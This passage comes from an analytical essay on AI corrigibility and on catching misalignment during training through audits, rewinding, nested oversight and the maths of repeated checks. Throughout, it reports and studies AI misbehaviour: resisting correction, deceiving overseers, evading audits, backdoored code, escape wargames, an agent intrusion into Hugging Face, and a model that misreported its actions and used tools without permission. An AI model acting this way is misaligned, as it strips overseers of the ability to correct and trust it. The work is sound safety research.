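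Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought Byrnes's form of argument proved too much, because one could also object that 1 + 1 = 2 requires 1 + 1 not to be 3, not to be 4, and so on forever. A single argument covers all these cases. Shah thought a single argument also covered the kinds of drift, namely that an intelligent AI that wants to stay corrigible will avoid changes that would make it stop being corrigible. Byrnes agreed that one reason could cover a million cases, but he wanted to know what the reason was, since an AI that wants to keep a goal may not be able to.

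Byrnes illustrated this with an AI that tries to do whatever its supervisor wants. It reads about psychology, realises how much she cares about her best friend, and gradually comes to care about the friend too. It then realises that the supervisor might one day want to hurt the friend, and decides that it wouldn't help her do so. It has stopped being corrigible without ever setting out to change its goals. Shah attributed this to the AI's mistaken belief that the supervisor's feelings would never change. He also thought the problem wasn't specific to corrigibility, since an AI trained to make money could lose its goal in a similar way. Byrnes denied that the AI in his story believed anything false. He agreed that goals of all kinds can drift, but said the basin was supposed to solve that problem.

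Shah understood the basin a little differently, arguing that if an AI is intelligent enough to keep its goals stable, and developers have given it a definition of corrigibility that is 95% correct, it will help them reach 100%. Byrnes replied with the example of an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it will not cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. This question will hardly ever come up, so the AI looks more than 99.9% corrigible. But it has a reason to resist any attempt to remove the exception, so Byrnes suggested it might be better to call the AI 0% corrigible. He allowed that some other definition of "95% corrigible" might make Shah's claim true, and thought finding one would be very useful.

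The frog exception would also be hard for an overseer to detect. If it affected one situation in a thousand, a check of 100 random situations would miss it about 90% of the time. In the drift model, an AI with this exception would already be outside the basin and would no longer correct itself, even though it cooperates in almost every situation.

The two also disagreed about timing. Shah expected goals to become more stable with intelligence. He said a toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain will press them, while an adult who knows what they do will not. Byrnes replied that it matters whether an AI becomes able to keep its goals stable before it becomes able to do great harm if they drift. Making AI more capable does not by itself change that order.

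Shah and Byrnes disagreed less about ordinary training pressure. Shah had understood the discussion to be about small random edits to a network, and said that a network trained on an objective that gave no incentive for corrigibility would certainly not stay corrigible. Byrnes thought that training a network on a perfect measure of corrigibility would keep it corrigible, however many parameters it had. No such measure exists, and an ordinary loss function cannot distinguish a corrigible model from a deceptive one that behaves the same way. Byrnes suggested, among other things, freezing an earlier version of the AI and letting it reverse later changes, so that the correction would come from outside the drifting model.

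### The lake and the ocean

Jeremy Gillen, formerly an alignment researcher at MIRI, criticized the basin metaphor in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025). He treats the basin as a version of ordinary engineering, in which people build something, watch it fail, understand why and improve it. He argues that this process stops working once there are no more visible failures to learn from.

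He compares developers with shipbuilders who must deliver a cargo ship that can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak that appears on the lake. Most of the work is predicting how the ocean will differ, from the force of the waves to the effects of salt and rust, which requires theory. An AI under test has little power and has done little learning of its own. After it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives, it will face conditions that no test reproduced.

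Gillen gives examples from human psychology of flaws that might appear only then. Someone can fail to notice a desire because they have never had the chance to satisfy it, or keep up good habits that they would drop after examining them. Someone else might behave well to please an imagined overseer, then find as they grow cleverer that the overseer is easy to fool. Like Hubinger, Gillen warns that training against a visible sign of trouble may hide the cause instead of fixing it.

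A corrigible AI is supposed to report such flaws. Gillen thinks that before conditions change, the AI can only speculate about them, as the researchers do, and that afterwards it may no longer want to report them. In the drift model, the 1% correction would then apply only to deviations that somebody can see.

Gillen imagined many designs that would pass every test and then go wrong, and he concludes from these exercises that iterating towards corrigibility is almost certain to fail. He acknowledges that searching for flaws can exaggerate their likelihood. His conclusion is also much stronger than the ship analogy can support. Builders who can't test a ship at sea have reason for caution, but they can't infer from that how likely it is to sink.

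In reply, one reader who had previously defended something like the basin agreed that there wasn't much of one, though he still thought that a roughly human-level AI that believed itself aligned could give real help. A second reader asked why there should be no middle period in which the AI meets the new problems and flags them while it still wants to. Gillen answered that people who notice they don't endorse a habit usually do so all at once. The second reader replied that people often lose their religion in stages, with doubts well before the break. Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy, with the developers as the pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time, and that this sometimes works. The length of the middle period would matter a great deal to a developer who checks every checkpoint, because a gradual change gives many chances to notice it.

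A third respondent defended convergence by arguing that an AI has every reason to study people's interests and accept corrections if it knows that its job is to serve those interests and that it doesn't fully understand them. As it becomes more capable, it can do more of this work itself. Gillen answered that such an AI stops deferring once it thinks it has learned enough, so a mistake in how it learns could become permanent. The respondent replied that a good reasoner always stays open to new evidence, and that the AI would be right to ignore people who kept changing their minds without reason. This defence assumes that the AI still wants to serve people's interests and is unsure only about what they are, but most of Gillen's examples involve an AI that turns out to want something else.

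Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, had proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal and had argued that almost-corrigible systems would help their makers improve them. He partly changed his mind after talking with Gillen and others. In 2025 he wrote that a small gradient descent update may change corrigibility a lot, because AIs with similar parameters may differ greatly in corrigibility, and the parameters of a slightly flawed AI may be far from those of any better one. He argued that the basin metaphor hides this difficulty because people picture AIs arranged by how corrigible they are, which places a near miss close to the target. Harms still thinks corrigibility is the most plausible target, according to the introduction to *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion between him and Gillen. Gillen doubts that aiming for it would produce better behaviour on an early enough attempt.

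### A theorem for many rounds and successor agents

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) tries to replace the metaphor with a proof. It models a game of T rounds between an AI assistant and a human with an off switch. In each round the assistant can act immediately, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. It can also create new agents. The assistant fails if, in any round, it doesn't wait for approval, lies, or takes a step that is irreversible by a measure of caution.

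The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores. They reward it for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights ensure that success at the task can never make up for a loss of safety. Nayebi's third theorem then bounds the probability of failure when the assistant has learned the scores imperfectly. It assumes the following:

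- In every round, and after every possible history, the learned reward is within a fixed distance of the true reward.
- The assistant's plan earns almost as much total reward as the best possible plan.
- Every agent that the assistant creates inherits its scores and weights.
- The number of rounds is finite, and a reward one round later counts for only a fraction γ as much.
- Each safety margin (how much better a safe choice scores than an unsafe one in a single round) is greater than 2Bγ / (1 − γ), where B is the most that the weighted scores for one round can add up to.

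Let E combine the learning error and the planning error, and let C be a number that grows as the safety margins approach their minimum. The theorem states that

P(any failure in T rounds) ≤ E × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

The long sum comes from discounting. A failure in a late round reduces the assistant's discounted reward very little, so a plan that is nearly optimal overall could still fail often near the end.

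For long runs, the theorem's bound puts no useful limit on how often the assistant would fail, though that doesn't mean it would fail. The margin for caution can't exceed the weight on caution, which is the smallest of four safety weights that all count towards B. That margin is therefore less than a quarter of B, and the last assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The assistant must then be nearly myopic, caring less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one. With γ that small, the sum exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, and the bound falls below 100% only if the combined error is less than one 400-millionth of the smallest margin. After 10,000 rounds, the sum has more than 9,500 digits.

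The theorem also covers gradual loss of control, measured by a meter L that runs from 0 to 1. If the assistant never fails in the sense above, the chance that L ever exceeds a level λ is at most exp(−λ² / 2T). When T is 10,000, this bound is 99.995% even for λ = 1. Fallenstein's argument gives a better bound. According to the theorem, L never rises in expectation. If that is right, the chance of L ever reaching 1 is no greater than its starting value, however many rounds there are.

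In the theorem, successors are safe because they inherit the scores, so the proof does not address whether an imperfect agent would choose to build a better one. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can rewrite an agent's values, no general procedure can decide whether the resulting agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a limited number of steps remains feasible.

In an extended version from 2025, Nayebi wrote that what remains is the ordinary machine learning problem of data coverage and generalisation. Gillen would regard that as most of the problem. The summary of the theorem uses mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem itself requires the learned reward to be nearly right in every possible history. An AI with an exception for Amazonian frogs could have a tiny average error and still break that assumption. The theorem also fixes the size of the error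 in advance, but a training run keeps changing the parameters that encode what the model has learned, so the error could grow from one checkpoint to the next.

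## The view that fallible checks suffice if the run can be rewound

If developers can return to an earlier checkpoint and train again whenever a check finds a problem, they don't have to rely on the model to correct its own drift. Any single check may fail, but an unacceptable model normally stays unacceptable, so the next check may find it.

### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on the AI company's alignment blog, sets out a plan of this kind. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's ball out of the gutters in a bowling alley. The essay doubts that researchers will understand misalignment well enough, soon enough, to predict whether a given attempt at training will succeed. It proposes that they concentrate on catching failures and correcting them, as follows:

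1. Developers start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text, and fine-tune it (train it further) to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points they audit it with many methods at once, including tools that examine its internal workings and prompts that take it out of its usual role as an assistant.
2. If an audit finds a sign of misalignment, they look for the approximate cause, for example by reading training logs or testing several earlier checkpoints.
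3. They rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change whatever seems to have caused the problem, and train again.
4. They repeat this until the audits find nothing more. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans.
5. After release they go on monitoring the model, and a serious warning sign sends them back to step 2.

Anthropic gives a small example from its own work. Evaluations of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task intended) on programming tasks. Changes to the fine-tuning partly fixed the problem.

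The plan depends on two hypotheses: that the process will probably reach a model with no remaining warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. The essay presents both as uncertain. It says that no auditing method is reliable enough alone, but that half a dozen good ones should expose any dangerous model with roughly the abilities of a human expert. It also says that the plan will probably weaken once models reason much better than people, because they might then evade the audits in ways no human tester had thought of.

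The essay assumes several audits rather than thousands, and it largely gives up on principled arguments for high confidence in a model's safety. An inductive argument is supposed to provide that confidence. But rewinding can be added to a scheme with any number of checks, and it considerably changes how their errors add up.

### What a second look is worth

Suppose the developers check the model afresh each time, so the 10% chance of missing a problem doesn't depend on earlier results. Suppose also that after each rejection they return the run to a checkpoint that really is acceptable. Let p_t be the probability that their current model, the latest one they have accepted, is unacceptable after t checks.

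The current model can be unacceptable after the next check in two ways. Either it was unacceptable before and the check missed this, which has probability m, or it was acceptable, training spoiled it and the check missed the change, which has probability c × m. So

p_(t+1) = m × p_t + cm × (1 − p_t)

This probability stops changing when

p = cm / (1 − m + cm) ≈ cm / (1 − m)

A sum gives the same answer. A change that arrives in the last stretch of training has to escape one check to reach the end of the run, a change from the stretch before that has to escape two, and so on:

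cm + cm² + cm³ + … = cm / (1 − m)

In the running example, the risk at the end is therefore 0.0001 / 0.9, or 0.011%. The formula doesn't include the number of checkpoints. The risk nearly reaches this level after a few checks and stays there whether the run has 10,000 checks or a million.

The risk that an unacceptable checkpoint passes its check at some point in the run is still 63%, because rewinding doesn't prevent the first miss. In 9,000 runs like this one, that would happen in about 5,700, but only about one would end with an unacceptable model. On average, it takes 1.1 further checks to catch a change that the first check missed.

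The table shows how the two risks depend on the miss rate when c is 1 in 1,000 and N is 10,000.

| Miss rate (m) | Risk over the run | Risk at the end | Average number of further checks needed to catch a missed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 0.001% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 63% | 0.011% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 99.3% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.9% | 10 |

If the run can be rewound, a check that misses half of all unacceptable models reduces the risk of ending with one to 1 in 1,000, and a check that misses nine out of ten keeps that risk below 1%. Both checks would be far too weak for an argument that needs every step to hold.

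These low figures depend much more on the misses being independent than on the miss rate being low. Repeating a check doesn't help with a kind of failure that it misses every time. Later checks are more likely to catch what earlier ones missed if they work differently. After its pre-deployment tests missed the failures of its long-running model, OpenAI added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

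### How far to rewind

When a check rejects a model, developers learn that the model is bad but not when it went bad. In the running example, nine out of ten true alarms concern a change from the latest stretch of training. In the tenth, at least one earlier check missed the change. If developers always returned to the most recent checkpoint that passed, then after about one true alarm in ten they would return to a model that was already unacceptable. They would probably notice, because the checks would reject nine out of ten of its successors and the run would stall.

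Developers could reduce the risk of restarting from a bad model by going back further. Discarding the last four checkpoints that passed, as well as the one that failed, would reduce that risk to 1 in 100,000 if misses are independent. Anthropic's plan is to investigate, which can include running a more detailed or more expensive version of the audit that raised the alarm.

False alarms limit how far back developers can afford to go. At a false alarm rate of 1%, 10,000 checks cause about 100 needless rewinds. If each one discards d earlier checkpoints in addition to the rejected one, the average progress per check, ignoring the much rarer true alarms, is

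(1 − f) − f × d

With d at zero, the run needs about 1% more checks than it would without false alarms, and with d at 4, about 5% more. At 50, the run takes more than twice as long, and at 99 the average progress is zero, so the developers would be unlikely ever to finish. Long rewinds are practical only if false alarms are rare or somebody investigates each alarm before discarding the work. Investigating an alarm isn't straightforward, because behavioural tests, as Anthropic notes, don't clearly distinguish a model's mistakes from intentional bad behaviour. Anthropic also notes that each rewind may throw away a large part of an expensive run.

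Retrying also becomes less safe as failures mount up. Suppose the training method is so poor that nine attempts in ten produce an unacceptable model. Developers who kept trying until one passed would need about five attempts on average. The probability that the model they accepted was unacceptable would be

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 48%

The check still catches 90% of bad models, but few of the models it tests are good. A series of rejections suggests that this is happening, which is a strong reason for the developers to change plans. Anthropic adds that each retry selects slightly for models that can evade the audits. It thinks thousands of retries might be harmless with an excellent set of audits, but a handful could be too many with only two or three audits.

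### Formal results on imperfect verification

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove two related theorems about AI agents that carry out a long chain of dependent steps. Each step is a call to a language model, not a stretch of training. In the first theorem, a verifier examines each result t times, and the agent tries the step again until all t checks accept. In the notation for training runs, an accepted result is wrong with probability

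q = c m^t / (c m^t + (1 − c)(1 − f)^t)

and the whole chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. This is the product formula again, because the agent never revisits a step it has accepted.

In the running example with a 1% false alarm rate, the theorem puts the risk over the run at 64% with one check per checkpoint, 9.7% with two and 1.0% with three. The first figure is slightly above 63% because every false alarm leads to another attempt, which may also go wrong. Extra checks do little harm compared with rare failures, since requiring three acceptances would reject about 3% of good checkpoints.

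The theorem assumes that attempts are independent, that repeated checks of the same result err independently, and that error rates don't depend on what the result contains. Each assumption is doubtful for a training run. A second attempt from the same checkpoint, on similar data, may well go wrong for the same reason as the first, and a model that passes an audit once will probably pass it again.

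The second theorem concerns cost. Suppose the agent verifies its work after every k steps and, if the verifier finds an error, goes back to the last verified state. Frequent checks are expensive, but with infrequent ones an error destroys more work. If a check costs as much as v steps, the cheapest interval is approximately

k = √(v / c)

If errors arise in 1 of every 1,000 stretches of training, a check that takes as much compute as ten stretches would be most efficient about once every 100 stretches. The theorem assumes that errors are independent and that the verifier never makes a mistake. Such a verifier catches every error, so the formula finds the most efficient schedule but does not measure the remaining risk.

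Zhao and colleagues tried the method on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra made an error on about 4.9% of steps. They checked every four steps, an interval set by a rule they had fixed beforehand. Only 1 of 100 chains failed with these checks, compared with about half without them, and the method used exactly the resources they had forecast. But a program supplied the formula for each segment, which made checking much easier than an audit for deception. Error rates also varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, so a model that assumed a single error rate and independent errors did not fit the data.

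### Harm that a rewind can't undo

Restoring an old checkpoint undoes changes to a model's parameters, but not anything the model has done in the meantime. The low risk at the end is therefore reassuring only if a model that one check wrongly passes does no lasting harm before a later check catches it. Such harm is irrecoverable, and its probability grows with the length of the run, as in Yudkowsky's calculation, no matter how good the final model is.

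In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer can retrain or discard the model behind such an attack, but can't undo the attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, argued that frontier training should take place without live internet access. The company had begun using sandboxes and virtual machines in clusters with no internet connection, and it set teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring most during training, when it is least certain that a model is aligned. These measures limit what a bad model can do before an audit finds it, though they don't make an audit more likely to find it.

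Another way to stop harm accumulating is to clear away the results of earlier mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers train the agent through debates in which two AI systems each have an incentive to expose the other's false claims. The agent then works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre and begin again.

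Buhl and colleagues allow for an agent that is sometimes dishonest. They argue that at most a small fraction of its actions are bad, that effective sabotage would take a certain number of bad actions, and that the agent can't take that many in one period. As an invented example, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per period, 1 in 1,000 is bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten in a single period is about 1 in 10 million, and the chance of this happening in any of 10,000 periods is about 1 in 1,000. If bad actions carried over from one period to the next, the agent would on average reach ten after ten periods.

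Even if the average error rate is low, an agent could behave well for many periods and then take ten bad actions together. Buhl and colleagues describe other ways the argument could fail. The agent might interfere with the reset, or separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they run on the same underlying system. Further training might also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions. Buhl and colleagues consider the overall argument weak with current techniques.

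A training run is harder to reset than a data centre. Each checkpoint is supposed to inherit what the last one learned, so developers can't remove an error in the parameters without also losing the useful training that followed it. In the debate scheme, the agent keeps learning between periods, and resetting its working environment would presumably not undo that learning.

### Overseers that descend from the missed model

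The repeated-check formula also assumes that the overseer does not get worse. If earlier checkpoints help to judge later ones, a wrongly passed model might pass a faulty successor, either on purpose or because it shares the fault.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky discussed a chain of this kind in the comments on Clymer's 2025 post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. Yudkowsky had asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI to tell them apart. Clymer imagined an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky working for three months. It would build and check a simulation of him working for six months, which would do the same for one of twelve months, and so on up to many decades. The change at each step would be small, so the main danger would be a successor that only pretended to be faithful.

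Clymer himself asked whether errors would compound. He thought they might well do so if nobody was looking for them, but that faithful simulations would be looking for them. The simulations could create varied successors, which would probably go wrong in slightly different ways and so could notice and repair each other's faults. He compared this to a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl, but said he didn't know whether the simulations could manage it.

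Yudkowsky doubted that the chain could begin, because he thought an AI able to simulate him would already be dangerous. Clymer agreed this might happen by default and said that preventing it was most of the work people had to do. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked what developers should do when they detected a scheming successor, since training against the signs would probably just produce a better schemer. Another participant suggested training a new model by a different method and using the detector only to judge the result. This is close to rewinding the run and trying again.

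Clymer conceded that the people at the start could not control the simulations at the end. Each generation can supervise the next on short tasks, but has to trust it to build the generation after that. He argued that trust could survive these handovers even though control did not. If so, one mistaken handover is very serious, because every later judgement depends on it.

How serious it is depends on how well the compromised overseer still works. Let m_later be the chance that a later check misses a model that an earlier check has already missed. The risk at the end then settles at

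cm / (1 − m_later + cm)

although when m_later is very close to 1, a run of 10,000 checks is too short for the risk to settle. The next table gives the risk at the end of the running example.

| Chance that each later check misses the same model | Risk at the end after 10,000 checks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.011% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.1% |
| 99.99% | 43% |
| 100% | 63% |

In the last row, the miss is irrecoverable and the product formula applies in full. The other rows show that a badly compromised overseer can still be useful. If it caught just one unacceptable successor in a hundred, the risk at the end would be about 1%. A careless model might do at least that well, but one that deliberately protected its successors would aim for the outcome in the last row.

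There is a little evidence that systems judge their own work badly. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports a company's tests of its own business assistant, in which a small separate model checks spreadsheets after another program has recalculated them. The check caught only about 20% of errors, and the assistant fixed about three-quarters of those, which rescued six tasks out of 400. When the large model that had produced the spreadsheets did the checking instead, it rescued two. The numbers are tiny and come from the vendor, and an ordinary spreadsheet mistake is very different from deception. But the result is consistent with the worry that an overseer tends to miss faults in its own work.

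Developers can limit the damage by using an overseer from outside the chain. Suppose each checkpoint judges the next, an unacceptable one passes all its successors, and an outside overseer with a 10% miss rate examines every hundredth checkpoint. If the overseer's misses are independent and developers rewind far enough after each alarm, the risk at the end of a run that finishes with an outside audit is about 0.1%. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive model checkpoints and training data where an evaluation requires them. Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

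### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI moved towards regular checks with the option of going back. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller training runs and evaluations produced more evidence of alignment.

In late September OpenAI proposed guidelines for making safety cases for frontier training itself. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several recommendations. Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that stop a run. Monitoring should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, and serious alerts should automatically pause the run. Agents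 should be unable to alter the records of what they did, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, and OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star".

By November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI said these requirements slowed its releases. Such reviews happen much less often than a verdict on every checkpoint would, but each comes just before a model gains wider access and could do more harm.

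GPT-6.1 Astra failed at this point. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a September Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company had cancelled the release. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes reaching for outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to keep the same base model and do more reinforcement learning on it.

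Much as in Anthropic's plan, an audit found a problem and the developers went back to an earlier version to try again. The rejection shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but one rejection is not enough to estimate how many unacceptable models the tests would pass. OpenAI's plan also assumes that the problem came from the later training. If the base model already had the fault, every new attempt would start from an unacceptable checkpoint, and the developers might learn this only after a series of similar failures.

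## Whether more frequent checks raise or lower the total risk

Developers can check a run of a million updates after every 1,000 updates or after every 100, and the choice changes both the number of steps and the risk of each step. Yudkowsky's argument about a billion modifications seems to favour fewer steps, since each one is another chance to fail. Hubinger wanted checks close together so that a model could not learn to deceive its overseer between them. Which policy is safer depends on how quickly ε falls as the checks get closer together.

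### How ε depends on the length of a stretch

Let T be the length of the whole run, so that each of N checks covers a stretch of length T/N. Suppose the per-step failure probability is proportional to this length raised to some power p:

ε = a × (T/N)^p

where a is a constant. The risk over the run is at most Nε, and close to it when Nε is small. Multiplying by N gives

Nε = a × T^p × N^(1 − p)

If p is 1, N cancels, so checking more often does not change this total. If p is 2, the total is proportional to 1/N, so ten times as many checks reduce it to a tenth. If p is less than 1, more checks increase it.

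The table applies this to the running example, in which ε is 1 in 10,000 when there are 10,000 checks.

| How ε changes with the length of a stretch | Risk over the run, 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks | 100,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its square (p = 2) | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| In proportion to it (p = 1) | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| With its square root (p = 1/2) | 27% | 63% | 96% |
| Not at all (p = 0) | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

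ε is the arrival rate times the miss rate, so p depends on how both rates change with the length of the stretch. If an unacceptable change is equally likely at every update, the arrival rate is proportional to that length. If the miss rate is also constant, p is 1.

For p to be 2, the miss rate must also shrink in proportion to the stretch. Hubinger's reasoning suggests that it might, because a shorter stretch gives the model less time to learn to fool its overseer. But shorter stretches can also make a check worse. An overseer that compares neighbouring checkpoints will find a small change harder to see than a large one, and may never notice a slow, steady drift. If halving the stretch doubled the miss rate, p would be 0.

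Even when p is 1, frequent checks help if developers can rewind the run and each check has a fresh chance of finding an earlier mistake. With 100,000 checks instead of 10,000, the arrival rate per stretch falls to 1 in 10,000, and the risk at the end falls from 0.011% to 0.0011%. The risk over the run is still 63%, but a later check typically catches a missed change after a tenth as much training. However, developers have to run ten times as many checks and, at the same false alarm rate, handle about ten times as many false alarms.

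### The best number of checks

Checking can also add a risk of its own. If developers feed each verdict back into training, every check gives the model another push towards passing without having the property. If each newly passed checkpoint becomes the next overseer, every check brings another handover that could go wrong. Suppose that such effects add a fixed minimum, ε₀, to the failure probability of every step, and that the rest of ε follows the square of the stretch. The total is then

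total risk ≈ A/N + N × ε₀

where A is aT². The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

N = √(A/ε₀), with a total of 2 × √(A × ε₀)

If A is 10 and ε₀ is 1 in 10 million, the best number of checks is 10,000. Each term contributes 0.1%, for a total risk of 0.2%. With 1,000 or 100,000 checks, the total would be about 1%. Developers wouldn't have to find the optimum exactly, since half or twice as many checks would give a total risk of 0.25%.

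This total is far below the 63% of the running example because A = 10 assumes a much better check. The running example has ten unacceptable changes on average in 10,000 stretches. At that rate, A = 10 requires a miss rate equal to the fraction of the run that each stretch covers, which is 1 in 10,000 instead of the example's 1 in 10. The result is also sensitive to the minimum, ε₀. If ε₀ were 1 in 100,000, the best number of checks would be 1,000 and the lowest possible total would be 2%.

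A minimum miss rate is much less harmful than a minimum ε. Suppose every check misses at least 0.1% of unacceptable changes, however soon it follows the last check. Ten unacceptable changes would then add about 1% to the total risk, whether developers divided the run into 10,000 stretches or a million. Extra checks would eventually stop helping, but they would not increase the risk, because dividing a stretch of training does not create more unacceptable changes. An optimal number of checks exists only if each check, or something that comes with it, can itself cause a failure.

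### Oversight through a chain of models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculated an optimum of this kind for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. They called the overseer the Guard and the model trying to evade it the Houdini.

Their calculation uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H,

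P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a 400-point advantage gives it odds of ten to one. Engels and colleagues had language models play against one another and fitted two ratings to each model for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They then compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model has mastered the game. Tests on a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

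They then used four games that resemble oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify and vote out one secret killer (the Houdini). Higher general ratings helped both sides, but the villagers more.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third, the Guard, judges them. On questions that test for common misconceptions, better models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters.
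- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it passes its tests but gives a wrong output for one chosen input, and the Guard looks for the alteration. Stronger Houdinis did better, and gained more from their ability than Guards did. They produced more backdoors that worked, but each working backdoor was no harder to detect.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and the Guard plays its monitor. A narrator model decides after five rounds whether the AI has escaped. Guards improved with general ability, while Houdinis hardly did.

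To oversee a much stronger model, developers can divide the gap in general ability into n equal levels. The overseers must succeed at every level, so Engels and colleagues multiplied the chances, as in the product formula for a training run. In the simplest case, each extra point of general rating adds one point to a model's skill in either role. Let g be the total gap in general ability, and let d be the Guard's advantage over an equally capable Houdini. Then

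P(all n levels succeed) = [1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − d)/400))]^n

More levels make each jump smaller, but each level is also another chance for the Guard to lose. With a gap of 1,000 points and a Guard's advantage of 800, a Guard as capable as its Houdini still loses about one game in a hundred. The chance of success therefore rises from 24% with one level to 86% with six, then falls to 77% with 20 and 35% with 100. Engels and colleagues show that when Guards have a very large advantage, the best number of levels is about the gap divided by 174, which here is also six. When an equally capable Houdini has the advantage, they calculate that a single level is best.

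For their own games, they estimated that the highest overall chance of success against a model 400 points stronger than the first Guard was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Even the Debate result is poor, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right in half of all single debates. As the gap in strength widened, the best number of levels rose for Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two levels were best for a middle range of gaps and one level was best for the largest.

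These figures are extrapolated from models dating from early 2025 or before, whose general ratings spanned only 274 points. The calculation also extends the fitted lines as if skill never plateaued, and it multiplies results from single games as if the levels were independent. Engels and colleagues warn that dependencies between real levels could make errors either accumulate or shrink.

Checkpoints resemble these levels in that developers choose how many to have, oversight must succeed at every step, and an approved model may help judge the next one. But neighbouring checkpoints are much closer in ability than neighbouring levels. If a run raised a model's rating by 400 points over 10,000 checkpoints, each checkpoint would gain an average of 0.04 points, so the overseer would lose about as often as it would to an equally capable opponent.

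The model under inspection in the games is also always hostile, because it is instructed to be. Every extra level therefore adds another opponent. An extra check in a training run does not add an unacceptable model, so the small optimal numbers of levels in nested oversight are not a reason to check a training run only a few times.

Engels and colleagues' calculation is closer to the case in which developers repeatedly build and trust new, stronger systems. They suppose that such projects recur at regular intervals and that any failure causes a permanent loss of control. If each project had a 90% chance of success, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after seven projects. Longer intervals would delay the loss, even if no single project became safer.

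### Sudden changes during fine-tuning

The power of p describes a run in which stretches of equal length carry equal risk. Some evidence suggests that risk can instead be concentrated in a short part of a run. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 updates, saving a checkpoint roughly every five, and trained copies on secure code for comparison.

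At each checkpoint, a model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and another model scored the completions for alignment. One sentence began with someone being betrayed by a person they trusted. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned than their secure copies in both runs, which used different random seeds. These were the largest Qwen model (235 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion). In one of the DeepSeek runs, the difference stayed near zero up to update 8 and then grew sharply.

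Across the seven affected runs, the last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference ranged from update 8 to update 36. The two Qwen runs differed only in random seed, but their last such checkpoints were at updates 12 and 24. A developer who used the second run to decide when to start checking could have started too late in the first.

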